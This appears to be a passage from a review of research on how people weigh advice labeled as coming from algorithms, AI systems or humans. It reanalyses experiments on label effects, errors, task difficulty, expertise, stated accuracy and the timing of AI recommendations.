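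Suppose, with invented figures, that people give a program's advice a weight of 0.50 and a colleague's 0.40. Each source then makes a serious mistake, and the weights fall to 0.40 and 0.30. The program still has more influence, but both weights fell by 0.10. If the program's weight had instead fallen by 0.25, to 0.25, while the colleague's still fell by 0.10, statisticians would call the 0.15 difference between the two drops an interaction between the source of the advice and the mistake.

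Interactions are hard to measure because they combine four averages instead of two. An experiment with four equal groups needs four times as many people to measure an interaction as precisely as a simple label effect. If weights have a standard deviation of 0.35, as in some of Logg and colleagues' experiments, a study of 400 people estimates an interaction only to within about 0.14 either way. A small study that finds no interaction is therefore weak evidence that people treat the two sources alike.

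An interaction between source and error can also appear when people apply the same rule to both sources but expect different accuracy. Suppose the judge's own error variance is 1, and the judge expects a variance of 0.5 from a program and 1.5 from a colleague. The formula for the most accurate weight gives the program 0.67 and the colleague 0.40. Both then make a mistake with a squared error of 4. If the judge counts the earlier expectation as three observations and averages in the new squared error, the expected variances rise to 1.375 and 2.125, and the weights fall to 0.42 and 0.32. The program's weight falls by 0.25 and the colleague's by only 0.08 because the mistake was more surprising from the program. The weight of a colleague expected to be as accurate as the program would also have fallen by 0.25.

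The limits of the scale can also create an interaction, at the bottom as well as the top. If a warning halves every weight, a weight of 0.60 falls by 0.30 and a weight of 0.20 falls by 0.10. This is an interaction in absolute terms, even though both weights fall by the same proportion. The limits can't explain an interaction in which a circumstance clearly raises one weight and lowers the other, but few of the interactions researchers have found take that form.

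### A machine's mistake and a person's

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose it over human judgment, even when its errors were smaller on average than the human's. The idea that people are especially unforgiving of machines is based in large part on these experiments, but they measured which source people chose, not how far people moved toward advice.

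In *Understanding algorithm aversion*, Prahl and Van Swol (2017) studied advice that people could use as much or as little as they liked. Human advice had no general advantage over automated advice. But after bad advice, people reduced their use of the automated advisor significantly more than their use of the human one. Participants also felt they had much more in common with the human advisor, although they had no personal relationship with either.

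This experiment is also the first of three in Prahl's dissertation, *Mortal Versus Machine* (2018). Across the three, people judged automated advisors more harshly than human ones after bad advice, especially when the automated advisor had replaced a human. But people can judge an advisor harshly without giving its advice less weight. The third study's title describes automated advice as "utilized but despised".

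A later experiment did not find the same immediate penalty. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, asked people to imagine managing flood protection beside a river. In each of ten rounds, participants forecast the water level, saw a forecast from either "an algorithm" or "an expert", revised their own and then learned the true level. The forecasts they saw were the same under both labels. The first was badly wrong and the other nine were good. Anyone who followed the first lost 30% of their starting tokens, which were worth money.

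The final sample had 87 people. Over the whole experiment, the 42 with the algorithm gave its advice an average weight of 0.40, and the 45 with the expert gave the expert's 0.31. Between the first round and the second, the weight changed by almost the same amount under both labels. The estimated difference was 0.007, but the reported standard error implies a 95% interval from about −0.27 to 0.28. The experiment might well have missed a difference of 0.2 in either direction. Leffrang and colleagues note that a larger sample might have revealed a difference.

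The mistake may also have had less effect because it came in the first round, before participants had built up trust in either advisor, and because the screen showed each advisor's average error over the last 34 periods, so participants could see that such a large error was unusual. The study also used the version of the weight that ignores direction, so moving away from the next forecast would have counted as reliance.

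Between the second round and the tenth, reliance on the algorithm rose by 0.28 more than reliance on the expert, or 0.32 more after adjusting for participants' initial expectations. These differences are large, but the interval for the first runs from about −0.02 to 0.57, and the interval for the second barely excludes zero. Both estimates also use only two of the ten rounds. Still, they are evidence against the idea that one mistake lastingly reduces a machine's influence. So is the algorithm appreciation that Darrah and colleagues found after showing people imperfect performance.

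The flood experiment usefully measured expectations at the start, and these looked similar for the algorithm and the expert, as did the first-round weights. The surprise explanation therefore predicts similar losses, and they were roughly similar. If Prahl and Van Swol's participants expected more of the automated advisor, the same explanation could account for their result. A larger experiment that matched expectations in advance could test this directly.

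### Harder questions

People generally take more advice when a question is harder, which makes sense if difficulty makes their own estimates worse. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) tested whether this increase depends on the source of the advice. In three preregistered experiments, about 1,500 participants in total estimated the number of people in ten photographs of crowds, which ranged from 15 to 5,000 people. Each of the five easy photographs was an enlarged quarter of one of the hard ones, so the two sets looked alike in other respects.

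The advice came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or was "the average guess of 5000 other people". In the first experiment, with 530 people, the advice was always the correct number. Difficulty raised the weight of the crowd's advice by 0.13 and the weight of the algorithm's by 0.17. The other two experiments found almost the same interaction between difficulty and the source of the advice.

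| Experiment | Advice | Extra weight for the algorithm on easy pictures (95% interval) | Further extra weight on hard pictures (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct; each person had one source | 0.108 (0.058 to 0.158) | 0.036 (0.004 to 0.068) |
| 2 | Correct; each person had both sources | 0.027 (−0.013 to 0.067) | 0.038 (0.002 to 0.074) |
| 3 | Half correct, half double the true number | 0.059 (0.000 to 0.118) | 0.037 (0.004 to 0.071) |

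Each interval for the interaction only just excludes zero, but different people took part each time, and combining the three estimates gives 0.037, with an interval of about 0.02 to 0.06. The interaction replicated, although one team obtained all three results with one task, and it is small. Someone who first guesses 1,000 people and sees advice of 2,000 moves about 130 further on a hard picture than on an easy one if the advice comes from the crowd, and about 170 further if it comes from the algorithm.

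Expected accuracy could easily explain a difference of that size. Suppose a crowded picture doubles the spread of a person's errors. Other people probably find it harder too, and if the spread of the crowd's errors also doubles, the best weight on the crowd's advice doesn't change. But if the person thinks software counts 5,000 heads about as well as 500, the best weight on the algorithm's advice rises, for example from 0.5 to 0.8. Bogert and colleagues adjusted for participants' confidence and accuracy, and in the second and third experiments for their comfort with numbers, but not for how accurate they expected each source to be on harder pictures.

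The result may not extend to other tasks. Bogert and colleagues mention that Logg and colleagues found no effect of difficulty on algorithm appreciation, while Abeliuk and colleagues (2020) found that people relied less on algorithms as forecasting tasks became harder. People might rely more on algorithms when counting is hard but more on humans when forecasting is hard if they think a hard forecast calls for judgment about unusual events.

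The first experiment also excluded 14 people who had either adopted the advice every time or ignored it every time. That is a small number, but people who copy every answer are the clearest case of the behavior that worries automation bias researchers. Among the rest, people with the algorithm became more confident in their own first guesses as the experiment went on and spent slightly less time on questions. The groups did not differ on the first question, before anyone had received advice.

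In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. Participants could suspect bad advice without seeing the correct answer, since 40 looks wrong for a picture of 20 people. On easy pictures, bad advice got 0.11 less weight than good advice when it came from the crowd and more than 0.14 less when it came from the algorithm. Bogert and colleagues describe this as a heavier penalty for the algorithm's bad advice. The interval for the difference between the two reductions runs from 0.001 to 0.068.

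The same numbers also mean that the algorithm label raised the weight of good advice more than that of bad advice. If the label had made people careless, it should have done the opposite. Bad advice still seems to have received more weight under the algorithm label (the 0.059 in the table), so the label led people to make larger errors, but they were at least as good at telling good advice from bad as they were without it.

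Hard pictures made people rely more on advice from both the crowd and the algorithm, even though they could no longer tell good advice from bad. The estimated effects of quality and difficulty imply that people gave advice that was double the true number about as much weight as correct advice, whichever source it came from.

### Distance from the first estimate

People may judge the quality of advice partly by its distance from their own estimate. In the six experiments by Schultze and colleagues, all with advice labeled as human, the weight rose steeply as advice moved away from the first estimate, then fell slowly as it moved farther. The computer set the advice at a chosen percentage above or below each person's estimate, so distance did not depend on how much the person knew.

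When the researchers combined the experiments, which had 344 participants, the weight peaked where the advice differed from the first estimate by about 64%. Their fitted curve implies a weight of roughly 0.15 at a distance of 5%, 0.32 at the peak and 0.27 at 150%. The rise was clear in every experiment, but the fall after the peak was significant in only three.

People mostly ignored the nearest advice, presumably because they saw a difference of 5% as no real disagreement. Social judgment theory, which psychologists developed to explain changes in attitudes, holds that people reject messages far from their own position, so beyond some point, more distant advice should shift their estimates less in absolute terms. A simpler stimulus-response model predicts that a larger gap always produces a larger shift, though perhaps with diminishing increases. The students' estimates fit the simpler model,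 since their shifts kept growing even when the advice was 150% higher than their own answer.

Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, compared the same two predictions for advice from a machine. They gave 157 British general practitioners descriptions of 20 imaginary patients whose symptoms might indicate colorectal cancer. For each patient, the doctors estimated how many of 100 similar people would have the disease, saw the figure from QCancer, a real risk calculator, and then estimated again. They had to retype even an unchanged estimate, so that nobody would keep it just to save effort.

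The doctors' first estimates differed from the calculator's by 16.5 percentage points on average, and they moved about 10 points toward it. They shifted more when the gap was larger. Each extra point of disagreement added about 0.8 points to the shift when the gap was small and about 0.6 when the gap was 50 points. Experienced doctors in an earlier interview study cited by Pálfi and colleagues had claimed to ignore an algorithm that contradicted them, but the doctors in this experiment did not ignore the calculator.

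In both studies, people became more certain when the advice was close to their first estimate. Students became more confident when a supposed fellow student nearly agreed with them. Doctors gave a range around each estimate, and they narrowed it more when the calculator's figure was closer to their own.

These similarities suggest that distance works in much the same way for human and machine advice, but they don't test whether its effect depends on the source, because the students received only human advice and the doctors only machine advice. The studies also measured distance differently, as a percentage of the first estimate in one and in percentage points of cancer risk in the other. Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, where large gaps seemed to matter most for enterprise AI, included both kinds of source but paired each with a different forecasting task.

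Schultze and colleagues' third experiment compared two human advisors, supposedly ranked 7th and 78th out of 100 for accuracy. Among 39 students, the weight of the better advisor's advice fell noticeably at large distances, while the other's hardly fell at all. The researchers attributed this to the weaker advisor's weight already being 0.11 lower on average, which left less room for a fall. The fourth experiment, with 104 students, found no such interaction between advisor and distance in the weights. If one of the advisors in the third experiment had been a computer, the result might have been mistaken for evidence that people respond differently to disagreement with machines.

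### Experts and laypeople

Logg and colleagues put the same four questions to 70 experts, who were national security professionals, and 301 laypeople. One asked them to guess the weight of the man in the familiar photograph. The others asked for the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The experts made forecasts at work more often than the laypeople, but that experience was relevant mainly to the last two questions.

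Laypeople gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the human advice. Experts gave both very little weight, which Pálfi and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.30. Expertise reduced the weight of the algorithm's advice more than that of the human advice, and this interaction between label and expertise was significant (p = 0.025).

But the experts' low weights leave little room for a label effect. If the algorithm label multiplied every weight by 1.5, a layperson's weight of 0.30 would rise by 0.15, while an expert's weight of 0.15 would rise by only 0.075. In their reanalysis, Himmelstein and Budescu also found that experts, like laypeople, adopted advice outright more often when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The two groups may therefore have responded to the label more similarly than their average weights suggest.

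It's also doubtful that expertise itself was responsible. The experts also discounted advice about the man's weight and about Tesla, where a career in security is little help. They differed from the laypeople in other ways: 67 of the 70 were men, and they were seven years older on average. Logg and colleagues compare the result with earlier research in which experienced attorneys gave less weight than law students did to advice on a likely verdict. General confidence in one's own judgment could explain both findings, and it would reduce the weight given to any advisor's advice.

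Laypeople forecast more accurately than experts when the advice came from the algorithm, and about as accurately when it came from a person. Logg and colleagues scored the forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2. The advice itself scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Britain, but 1.55 on the sanctions, because it put their chance at 12% and a government imposed them two days before the deadline. Ignoring the advice would often have been better on that question, so the experts' lower overall accuracy must come from the other questions.

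The doctors in Pálfi and colleagues' study were experts too, yet they gave the calculator an average weight of 0.54. They adopted its figure outright in 27% of cases and kept their own in 29%. In comparable studies of human advice, people chose the advisor's figure less than 10% of the time. The higher rate fits the idea that machine advice encourages full adoption, but it could equally reflect the doctors' respect for a validated medical tool. Doctors may also know a lot about cancer but not be used to stating its probability as a number.

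Military training makes little difference to how often people reject good advice from AI, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). Samples from the United States Military Academy and the general public both rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The study counted yes-or-no decisions about an AI system, so it doesn't show how far people moved toward the advice or how they would have treated advice from a person. Still, together with the doctors' results, these findings make it hard to argue that experts as a group resist advice from machines.

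### Stated accuracy

When people can learn from experience how accurate an advisor is, they adjust the weight they give to human and machine advice by similar amounts. Pálfi and colleagues cite an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which judges who received feedback gave a poor human advisor a weight of 0.26 and a good one 0.52. In Love and colleagues' experiment, accuracy changed the weight people gave to the computer's recommendations by about as much, though the tasks were so different that the close match is probably luck.

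Telling people about a system's accuracy may work differently from letting them observe it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) lists several experiments in which people relied more on systems after reading about or observing higher accuracy. Half of Pálfi and colleagues' doctors read how researchers had built the calculator and that it distinguished patients with cancer from those without about 90% of the time. After adjusting for distance, however, these doctors moved only 0.4 points further toward the calculator's figure than the others did, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9.

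Researchers have to vary both the source of advice and its stated accuracy to see whether accuracy information works differently for people and machines. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, did this with human experts, algorithms and systems that combine the two. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, did it with an estate agent and a valuation program.

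Their 410 online participants estimated the value of a house they imagined owning, either to decide whether to sell it or to report the figure on a loan application. The agent or program then suggested a value 6% below the participant's own. Half also read that 90% of the advisor's valuations were within $5,000 of the sale price. The table gives the average weights. Those for the agent in the selling condition are approximate because they were calculated from the averages for both advisors, assuming equal group sizes.

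| Advisor | Purpose | Weight without stated accuracy | Weight with stated accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Selling | about 0.57 | about 0.67 | about +0.10 |
| Program | Selling | 0.53 | 0.65 | +0.12 |
| Agent | Loan application | 0.58 | 0.79 | +0.21 |
| Program | Loan application | 0.72 | 0.70 | −0.02 |

Stated accuracy helped the program and the agent about equally among people deciding whether to sell, but helped only the agent among people filling in a loan application. Aghazadeh and colleagues had predicted a similar result. They reasoned that people who may have to justify a figure to a lender examine the advisor more critically, so a stated accuracy of 90% draws their attention to the program's mistakes.

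A simpler explanation is that the program's weight had less room to rise. Without any accuracy figure, people already gave it a weight of 0.72 on the loan application, perhaps because a computer's valuation looks objective to a lender. In a follow-up with 101 people, 54% of those asked for an objective estimate chose the program, compared with 37% of those asked for an accurate one. Aghazadeh and colleagues consider the possibility of a ceiling but doubt it, because stated accuracy made the agent seem more credible but not the program. The agent's 0.79 also shows that a weight above 0.72 was possible. Still, people who already assume that a program is about 90% accurate learn nothing from being told so, and the same would be true of an agent with a well-known record.

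The weights are surprisingly high for advice only 6% away from the first estimate. Schultze and colleagues' students usually ignored advice that close. A 6% difference is trivial in a guess about the distance between two capitals, but on a $400,000 house it is $24,000. The effect of the advice's distance from the first estimate evidently depends on what is at stake, so a comparison between sources has to hold both the task and the percentage difference constant.

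The statistical evidence for the three-way pattern of source, purpose and stated accuracy is also thin. The reported p-value of 0.02 is for a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided figure is just under 0.05. This pattern and the interaction with expertise each come from a single experiment. Support for the interaction with errors is mixed, because Prahl and Van Swol found a larger penalty for the machine, but the flood experiment was too small to confirm or rule out such a difference. Only the interaction with difficulty was nearly the same size when the researchers who found it repeated their experiment, and in that case the weights on human and machine advice moved in the same direction.

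## Why people discount advice from humans and machines

Psychologists have three main explanations of egocentric discounting. People may recall their own reasons but not the advisor's, stay too close to their first estimate, or overrate their own ability. Pálfi and colleagues note that more than one can be true at once. The explanations come mostly from research on human advice, so it isn't immediately obvious what each implies for advice from a machine.

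### Access to reasons

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people discount advice because they weight an opinion by the evidence they can recall for it, and they can recall more evidence for their own. For example, a student who dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 might half remember an old photograph of steamships, but all she has from her advisor is the number 1830. Later work, including *Seeking advice*, calls this the informational asymmetry account.

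One of Yaniv's experiments supports the premise about evidence. The computer produced advice by adding a set number of years to each student's first answer or subtracting it, so that half the advice pointed toward the true date and half pointed away. Students gave an average weight of about 0.34 to advice that pointed toward the true date and 0.28 to advice that pointed away. Both kinds of advice were equally far from the first answers, so the students presumably remembered something that favored the better advice.

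Yaniv also found that students who knew more discounted advice more. The half with the more accurate first answers gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the other half gave it 0.33. He suggests that people who know more recall more evidence for their own view, but a judge who cared only about accuracy would also give advice less weight when they knew more. If the errors were independent and similarly distributed, the average errors of the students and their advisors imply best weights of about 0.47 for the more accurate half and 0.64 for the other. Both groups gave advice around 0.3 less weight than that, so greater knowledge doesn't seem to have made the discounting worse.

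Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel report from earlier work that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. This fits the account rather well, because additional answers given without explanation add no new reasons.

A program's reasons are usually at least as hidden as a person's, so people should discount its advice too, but it is less clear whether they should discount it more than a person's. A student can imagine how another student might arrive at an answer of 1830, but may have no idea how a program would. But the word "algorithm" suggests that the number was calculated, which could itself count as a reason to accept it. The account is therefore compatible with both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation, which makes it hard to test by changing only whether the advice is labeled as human or algorithmic.

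This explanation predicts that people will rely more on advice when they learn the reasons behind it. Pálfi and colleagues' study counts against that prediction, because the doctors in it moved hardly any further toward the cancer calculator's figure after reading how researchers had built it. However, the doctors read about the general method, not why the calculator gave a particular patient a particular risk. A better test would give the reasons for each piece of advice.

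### Anchoring on the first estimate

Anchoring means starting from a number and adjusting it too little. One explanation for discounting advice is that judges anchor on their own first estimate and stop adjusting too soon, perhaps at the first value that seems plausible. Many experiments encourage this by displaying the first estimate next to the advice.

The anchor is the judge's own number, so it should hold people back equally whether the advice comes from a person or a machine. Anchoring could therefore explain why people discount both, but not why changing the label changed the weight by about 0.15 in Logg and colleagues' experiments. (A program that gave its figure before the judge had one could become the anchor itself, but so could a colleague who spoke first.)

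In separate studies, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people who took another person's perspective were far less egocentric, weighted the available opinions more equally, and gave more accurate answers than people who answered from their own perspective. The pattern was similar in a study that never asked for a first estimate, so writing down a number can't be the whole cause of the egocentrism. People might still have formed an estimate silently and anchored on it.

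The peaks that Soll and Larrick found at weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 are a more serious problem for the anchoring explanation. Someone who anchors on their own estimate and adjusts too little should end up partway toward the advice, so anchoring doesn't explain why the same person would adopt one piece of advice outright and ignore the next.

### Overrating one's own ability

People may also discount advice because they wrongly think they are more accurate than the advisor. If so, they combine their own estimate with the advice sensibly, given that belief. They should give more weight to a machine wherever they think machines do better, and they should stop discounting advice once they learn how accurate each party is. This would explain most of the label effects without assuming any special attitude toward machines.

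Overconfidence can explain why people discount advice only if they believe they are more accurate than their adviser. Someone who thinks that they and their adviser are both right 70% of the time, when both are right only 50% of the time, is overconfident but should still average the two estimates.

Yaniv objects that people's tendency to overrate themselves doesn't readily explain why less knowledgeable students gave advice more weight. This objection seems weak, since people can overrate themselves and still know roughly how they compare with others. An experiment that measured what people believed about themselves and their advisors provides a stronger objection.

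In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) gave participants advice from advisors they knew were artificial. Participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second and marked the direction in which some of them were moving together. An answer within 10 degrees of the true direction counted as accurate. Participants then rated their confidence, saw the advisor's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one.

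Each participant did this 54 times with each of seven advisors, which the researchers modeled on the participant's own performance. One advisor matched the participant's accuracy, average confidence and ability to tell good answers from bad. Two differed in accuracy, one 20 percentage points higher and the other 20 points lower, and two differed in confidence, one higher and the other lower. Of the remaining two, one had confidence that closely tracked its accuracy, and the other had confidence unrelated to its accuracy.

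In the first experiment, the 46 participants were accurate 46% of the time on average and their advisors 45%. The average weight of advice should have been about one half, but it was 0.36. After each set of trials, participants estimated how often they and the advisor had been accurate. On average, they estimated 55% for themselves and 56% for the advisor, overrating both by about the same amount. By the formula for the best weight, 0.36 would suit someone who thought the advisor's error variance was 1.8 times their own, but nothing in these estimates suggests that participants believed this.

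In a second experiment, another 43 people saw their own record and the advisor's before each set of trials. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.35. Zonca and colleagues also scored how close each weight was to the best one, with 1 as a perfect score. Showing people the records improved the score by only 0.01 (interval −0.02 to 0.05).

The best weights in this comparison came from a Bayesian model that calculated the best answer on each trial from everything the participant could have known. With the more accurate advisor, participants' final answers were accurate 12 percentage points less often than the model's in the first experiment and 10 points less often in the second. Participants gave better advisors more weight, but not nearly enough. Zonca and colleagues compare this to anchoring. If the analogy holds, people seem to stay close to a habitual weight rather than to a first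 estimate.

An older experiment that Pálfi and colleagues describe supports the same conclusion. Gardner and Berry had students choose drug doses for imaginary intensive care patients and gave them good advice from an algorithm. The students could watch the patients' vital signs respond to the doses, yet they gave the advice a weight of only 0.25.

Overconfidence may still play a part. Zonca and colleagues' first group averaged 69% confidence in their initial answers, well above the 55% accuracy they later estimated for themselves. In the second experiment, average confidence was still 63%, although participants had seen that they were accurate less than half the time. More overconfident participants also discounted advice more, though the difference was only about 0.03. Knowing their record may not help people much when they make a decision.

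The experiment also refines the access account. Participants could see how confident the advisor was, which told them something about the strength of its evidence. Compared with the Bayesian model, they underused both their own confidence rating and the advisor's, but the shortfall was more than seven times as large for the advisor's. People may find their own feeling of certainty more persuasive than a report of someone else's, even when both are equally good guides.

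Nobody in these experiments received the same advice from a person. The weights of 0.36 and 0.35 are close to the average of 0.39 in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis. One would expect this if people make the same mistake with any advisor, but the tasks differ too much for it to be strong evidence.

### Evidence and social pressure

The explanations so far treat advice as evidence, but people may also follow others for social reasons. Psychologists call the use of other people's opinions as evidence informational influence. Normative influence comes from wanting approval or fearing disapproval. An employee who repeats the boss's sales forecast because the boss knows the market shows informational influence. One who repeats it to avoid annoying the boss shows normative influence. (People also take advice to share responsibility for the outcome.)

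People may follow human advice partly to avoid annoying the adviser, a form of normative influence, but few worry about annoying a machine. If normative influence explains much of the weight people give to human advice, then they rely on human and machine advice for partly different reasons, even when they give both the same weight.

Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues tried to measure the two influences separately in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (2026). They asked 60 people to imagine being an assistant physician deciding whether a patient had appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, a disease of the colon. In each of 52 scenarios, participants learned one symptom, saw diagnoses from one to three clinicians, some human and some AI, then chose a disease and stated how likely they were to be right. They earned a small bonus for a correct choice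 and another if their stated probability was close to the right one.

Every symptom and every clinician had a stated accuracy of 66.7%. By Bayes' theorem, if the two diseases start out equally likely, each piece of information doubles the odds of the disease it favors. One piece raises that disease's probability to 67%, two that agree raise it to 80%, and three raise it to 89%. Two pieces that favor different diseases cancel out.

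Zhong and colleagues then estimated how strongly participants responded to each type of information. For their first study, the model amounts to:

log odds of appendicitis = b + (w₁ × symptom + w₂ × human advice + w₃ × AI advice) × log 2

The value for each type of information is the number of pieces for appendicitis minus the number against, and b is a general leaning toward one disease. A weight of 1 means participants used the information exactly as Bayes' theorem requires. The weight of advice uses a different scale, on which 1 means adopting the advice completely.

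| Information | Weight in first study | Probability after one piece, starting from 50% | Weight in second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 1.41 | 73% | 0.72 |
| Human clinician | 1.00 | 67% | 0.30 |
| AI clinician | 0.87 | 65% | 0.30 |

(The probabilities follow from the first study's weights and leave out the general leaning b.)

Zhong and colleagues compared informational influence by checking whether confidence rose with the strength of the evidence in the same way when more of the clinicians were AI. They found no significant difference. The result also passed an equivalence test, but only narrowly, and the test could rule out only a large difference. They acknowledge that there may still be a small or medium difference.

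In one study, the stated accuracies of human and AI clinicians were equal, so the researchers took any extra weight on human advice as normative influence. Participants followed the symptom 84% of the time when only human clinicians agreed with it and 78% of the time when only AI clinicians did. Human advice had a weight of 1.00 and AI advice 0.87, a difference that was also statistically significant. The difference is small in practice, because one human diagnosis moves a participant from 50% to 67% and one AI diagnosis moves them to 65%.

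The second study, with 50 people, varied the clinicians' accuracy and displayed it in every scenario. Three clinicians of one type, human or AI, faced a single clinician of the other. Participants followed the majority about 75% of the time when its members were more accurate than the lone clinician, and just under a third of the time when they were less accurate. The human advantage disappeared, as these figures were nearly identical for human and AI majorities.

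People may favor human advice only when they don't keep in mind how accurate each source is. The first study gave the accuracy only once, at the start, so participants may have relied on their general impressions of doctors and AI. But participants in the second study used all the evidence poorly, choosing the more likely disease 68% of the time whether its probability was 56% or 99%. If AI advice had been at the same proportional disadvantage as in the first study, its weight would have been only about 0.04 lower, a difference that might well go undetected with 50 participants.

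### Whether the extra weight is normative

Zhong and colleagues define normative influence broadly, as extra weight given to one source over another that is equally valid, when nobody applies social pressure. They argue that people can absorb social norms and follow them automatically. This is plausible because someone who has learned to respect doctors may defer to a hypothetical doctor in a questionnaire.

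But Zhong and colleagues' method counts anything the stated accuracies don't explain as normative, and doubts about the AI's accuracy would have the same effect. We would expect a weight of 0.87 from a participant who thought the AI clinicians were right about 65% of the time instead of 67%, so very little skepticism would be enough to produce the whole difference. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have considered the human advice more valid.

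Participants might also have assumed, as the researchers mention, that several AI clinicians ran on the same software. A second AI diagnosis would then add less evidence than a second human one. The average weight per diagnosis would fall even if people fully trusted a single AI clinician, and whether or not they approved of AI clinicians.

The weight of 1.41 on the symptom shows the problem with the definition most clearly. The symptom was no more accurate than any clinician, so by the same reasoning it exerted strong normative influence, but nobody seeks the approval of abdominal pain. (This weight is also awkward for the usual explanations of discounting. Participants had made no first estimate to anchor on, and a nurse reported the symptom, so it did not depend on their own skill.)

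"Source preference" would be a better name for the extra weight people give human advice until researchers show that it depends on social consequences. To test this, they could tell some participants that the clinicians will see their final decision and others that nobody will. The case for normative influence would be much stronger if participants gave human advice more weight when the clinicians could see the decision, but gave AI advice the same weight either way.

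### Beliefs about ability and dislike of algorithms

An economist would divide the possible causes differently, into what people believe about algorithms and whether they dislike them. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, adapted a model of gender discrimination to separate the two. In the model, the advantage of a human's answer over an identical answer from an algorithm is:

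human advantage = k × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

The number k, between 0 and 1, measures how much people rely on their beliefs about the source, and it is higher when an answer is hard to judge on its merits. Suppose, in invented units, that people rate human ability 2 points higher and dislike algorithms by an extra 0.5. The human advantage is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 = 2.1 if k is 0.8, and 0.9 if k is 0.2. If people can check the answer perfectly, k is 0 and only the 0.5 from dislike remains. Aversion to algorithms therefore suggests beliefs about ability if it shrinks as answers become easier to judge, and dislike if it stays the same.

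Antoniou tested this with 349 people in the UK, who each marked five answers to economics questions as correct or incorrect. Some read that the answers came from economists, some read that they came from AI chatbots, and the rest read nothing about the source, but the answers were the same in all three groups. Half the participants saw objective questions, which had a clear mathematical answer, and half saw subjective ones, such as whether a rent freeze would ease a housing crisis. Participants earned £0.50 for each answer they judged correctly.

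Humans had no clear advantage on either subjective or objective questions. The score was the number of answers a person marked correct minus the number marked incorrect. Economists scored 0.26 higher than chatbots on subjective questions, with an interval of about −0.4 to 0.9, and 0.12 lower on objective questions, with an interval of about −0.9 to 0.6. In the model, a belief that favored humans could cancel out a dislike of humans, or the reverse, but Antoniou found no sign of this among the questions on which participants largely agreed.

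The intervals do not rule out modest effects. Changing one answer from incorrect to correct raises the score by 2, so an advantage of 0.9 would mean that the share of answers people marked correct was about nine percentage points higher when the answers came from economists. That is larger than the six-point gap in Zhong and colleagues' first study. Antoniou estimates that the experiment had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small to moderate effect.

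The comparison between question types is also doubtful. It assumes that subjective answers are harder to judge, but participants judged 1.18 more of the five answers correctly when the questions were subjective. If subjective answers were easier to judge, the model's prediction would be reversed. The experiment also measured whether people endorsed an answer, not how far they moved their own estimates toward it. The results are evidence against a strong dislike of algorithms, but they don't show how such a dislike would affect the weight of advice.

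### Which causes would make machines different

Anchoring doesn't depend on who gives the advice, so it implies no difference in kind between discounting a person's advice and discounting a program's. A remedy such as having people consider the question from someone else's perspective should help about as much with a program's advice as with a colleague's.

False beliefs about accuracy can make people weigh advice very differently depending on whether it is labeled as coming from a person or a program. The difference is only one of degree, because people would treat the two alike if they expected the same accuracy from both. These beliefs can be unfair. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisors lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, so a sharp fall in trust after a machine's mistake may not be specific to machines.

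The access account holds that people discount advice because they cannot see the reasons behind it. This could imply that people's discounting of human and machine advice differs in degree or in kind. If hearing the reasons raised the weight of advice equally for both sources, the difference would be one of degree. But people may find a colleague's reasoning easy to follow because it resembles their own, and get no help from a program's explanation. Explanations would then raise the weight of the colleague's advice only, and the difference would be one of kind.

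Normative influence or dislike of algorithms would clearly make responses to human and machine advice differ in kind, since either would persist among people who expected the same accuracy from both sources. There is little evidence for either. The preference for human advice in Zhong and colleagues' first study is so small that a slight doubt about AI could explain it, and Antoniou found no clear dislike. Beliefs about accuracy are the more likely cause of the label effects, although they can't explain why Zonca and colleagues' participants discounted advisors they considered their equals. Researchers could check this by adding a human label to that experiment and comparing how much weight participants gave each source when they estimated both to be equally accurate.

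## Reliance that a weight of advice does not capture

In nearly all the comparisons between labels, people commit to an estimate, see another one and then revise their own. Researchers on automation bias mostly studied other situations. A cockpit alarm goes off whether or not the pilot has formed a view, and some of the worst errors happen when it doesn't go off. A critic could say that judge-advisor experiments compare reliance on people and machines only where it is most alike, and that the main differences are in other situations.

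### Advice that comes before judgment

The formula for the weight of advice needs an estimate made before seeing the advice, but many aids give advice before people can form one. A search engine, for example, may show an AI summary above the links, so people read it before they have an opinion. If this makes them rely on the summary more, judge-advisor experiments understate reliance on such aids.

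*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each classroom scenario, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons. One group answered, read an AI recommendation and answered again. A second group read the recommendation with the scenario before answering, and a third worked without AI.

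Half of the twelve recommendations matched the answer an expert panel preferred, and half contained a deliberate mistake but were written just as professionally. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement and proposed calling on students at random.

When the recommendation was misleading, trainees who answered before reading it reproduced it in full 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those who read it first. They also gave the experts' answer more often (53.5% against 37.3%). With good recommendations the two groups did about equally well (65.2% and 66.2%), although the estimates are uncertain enough that answering first could have lowered performance by around ten percentage points.

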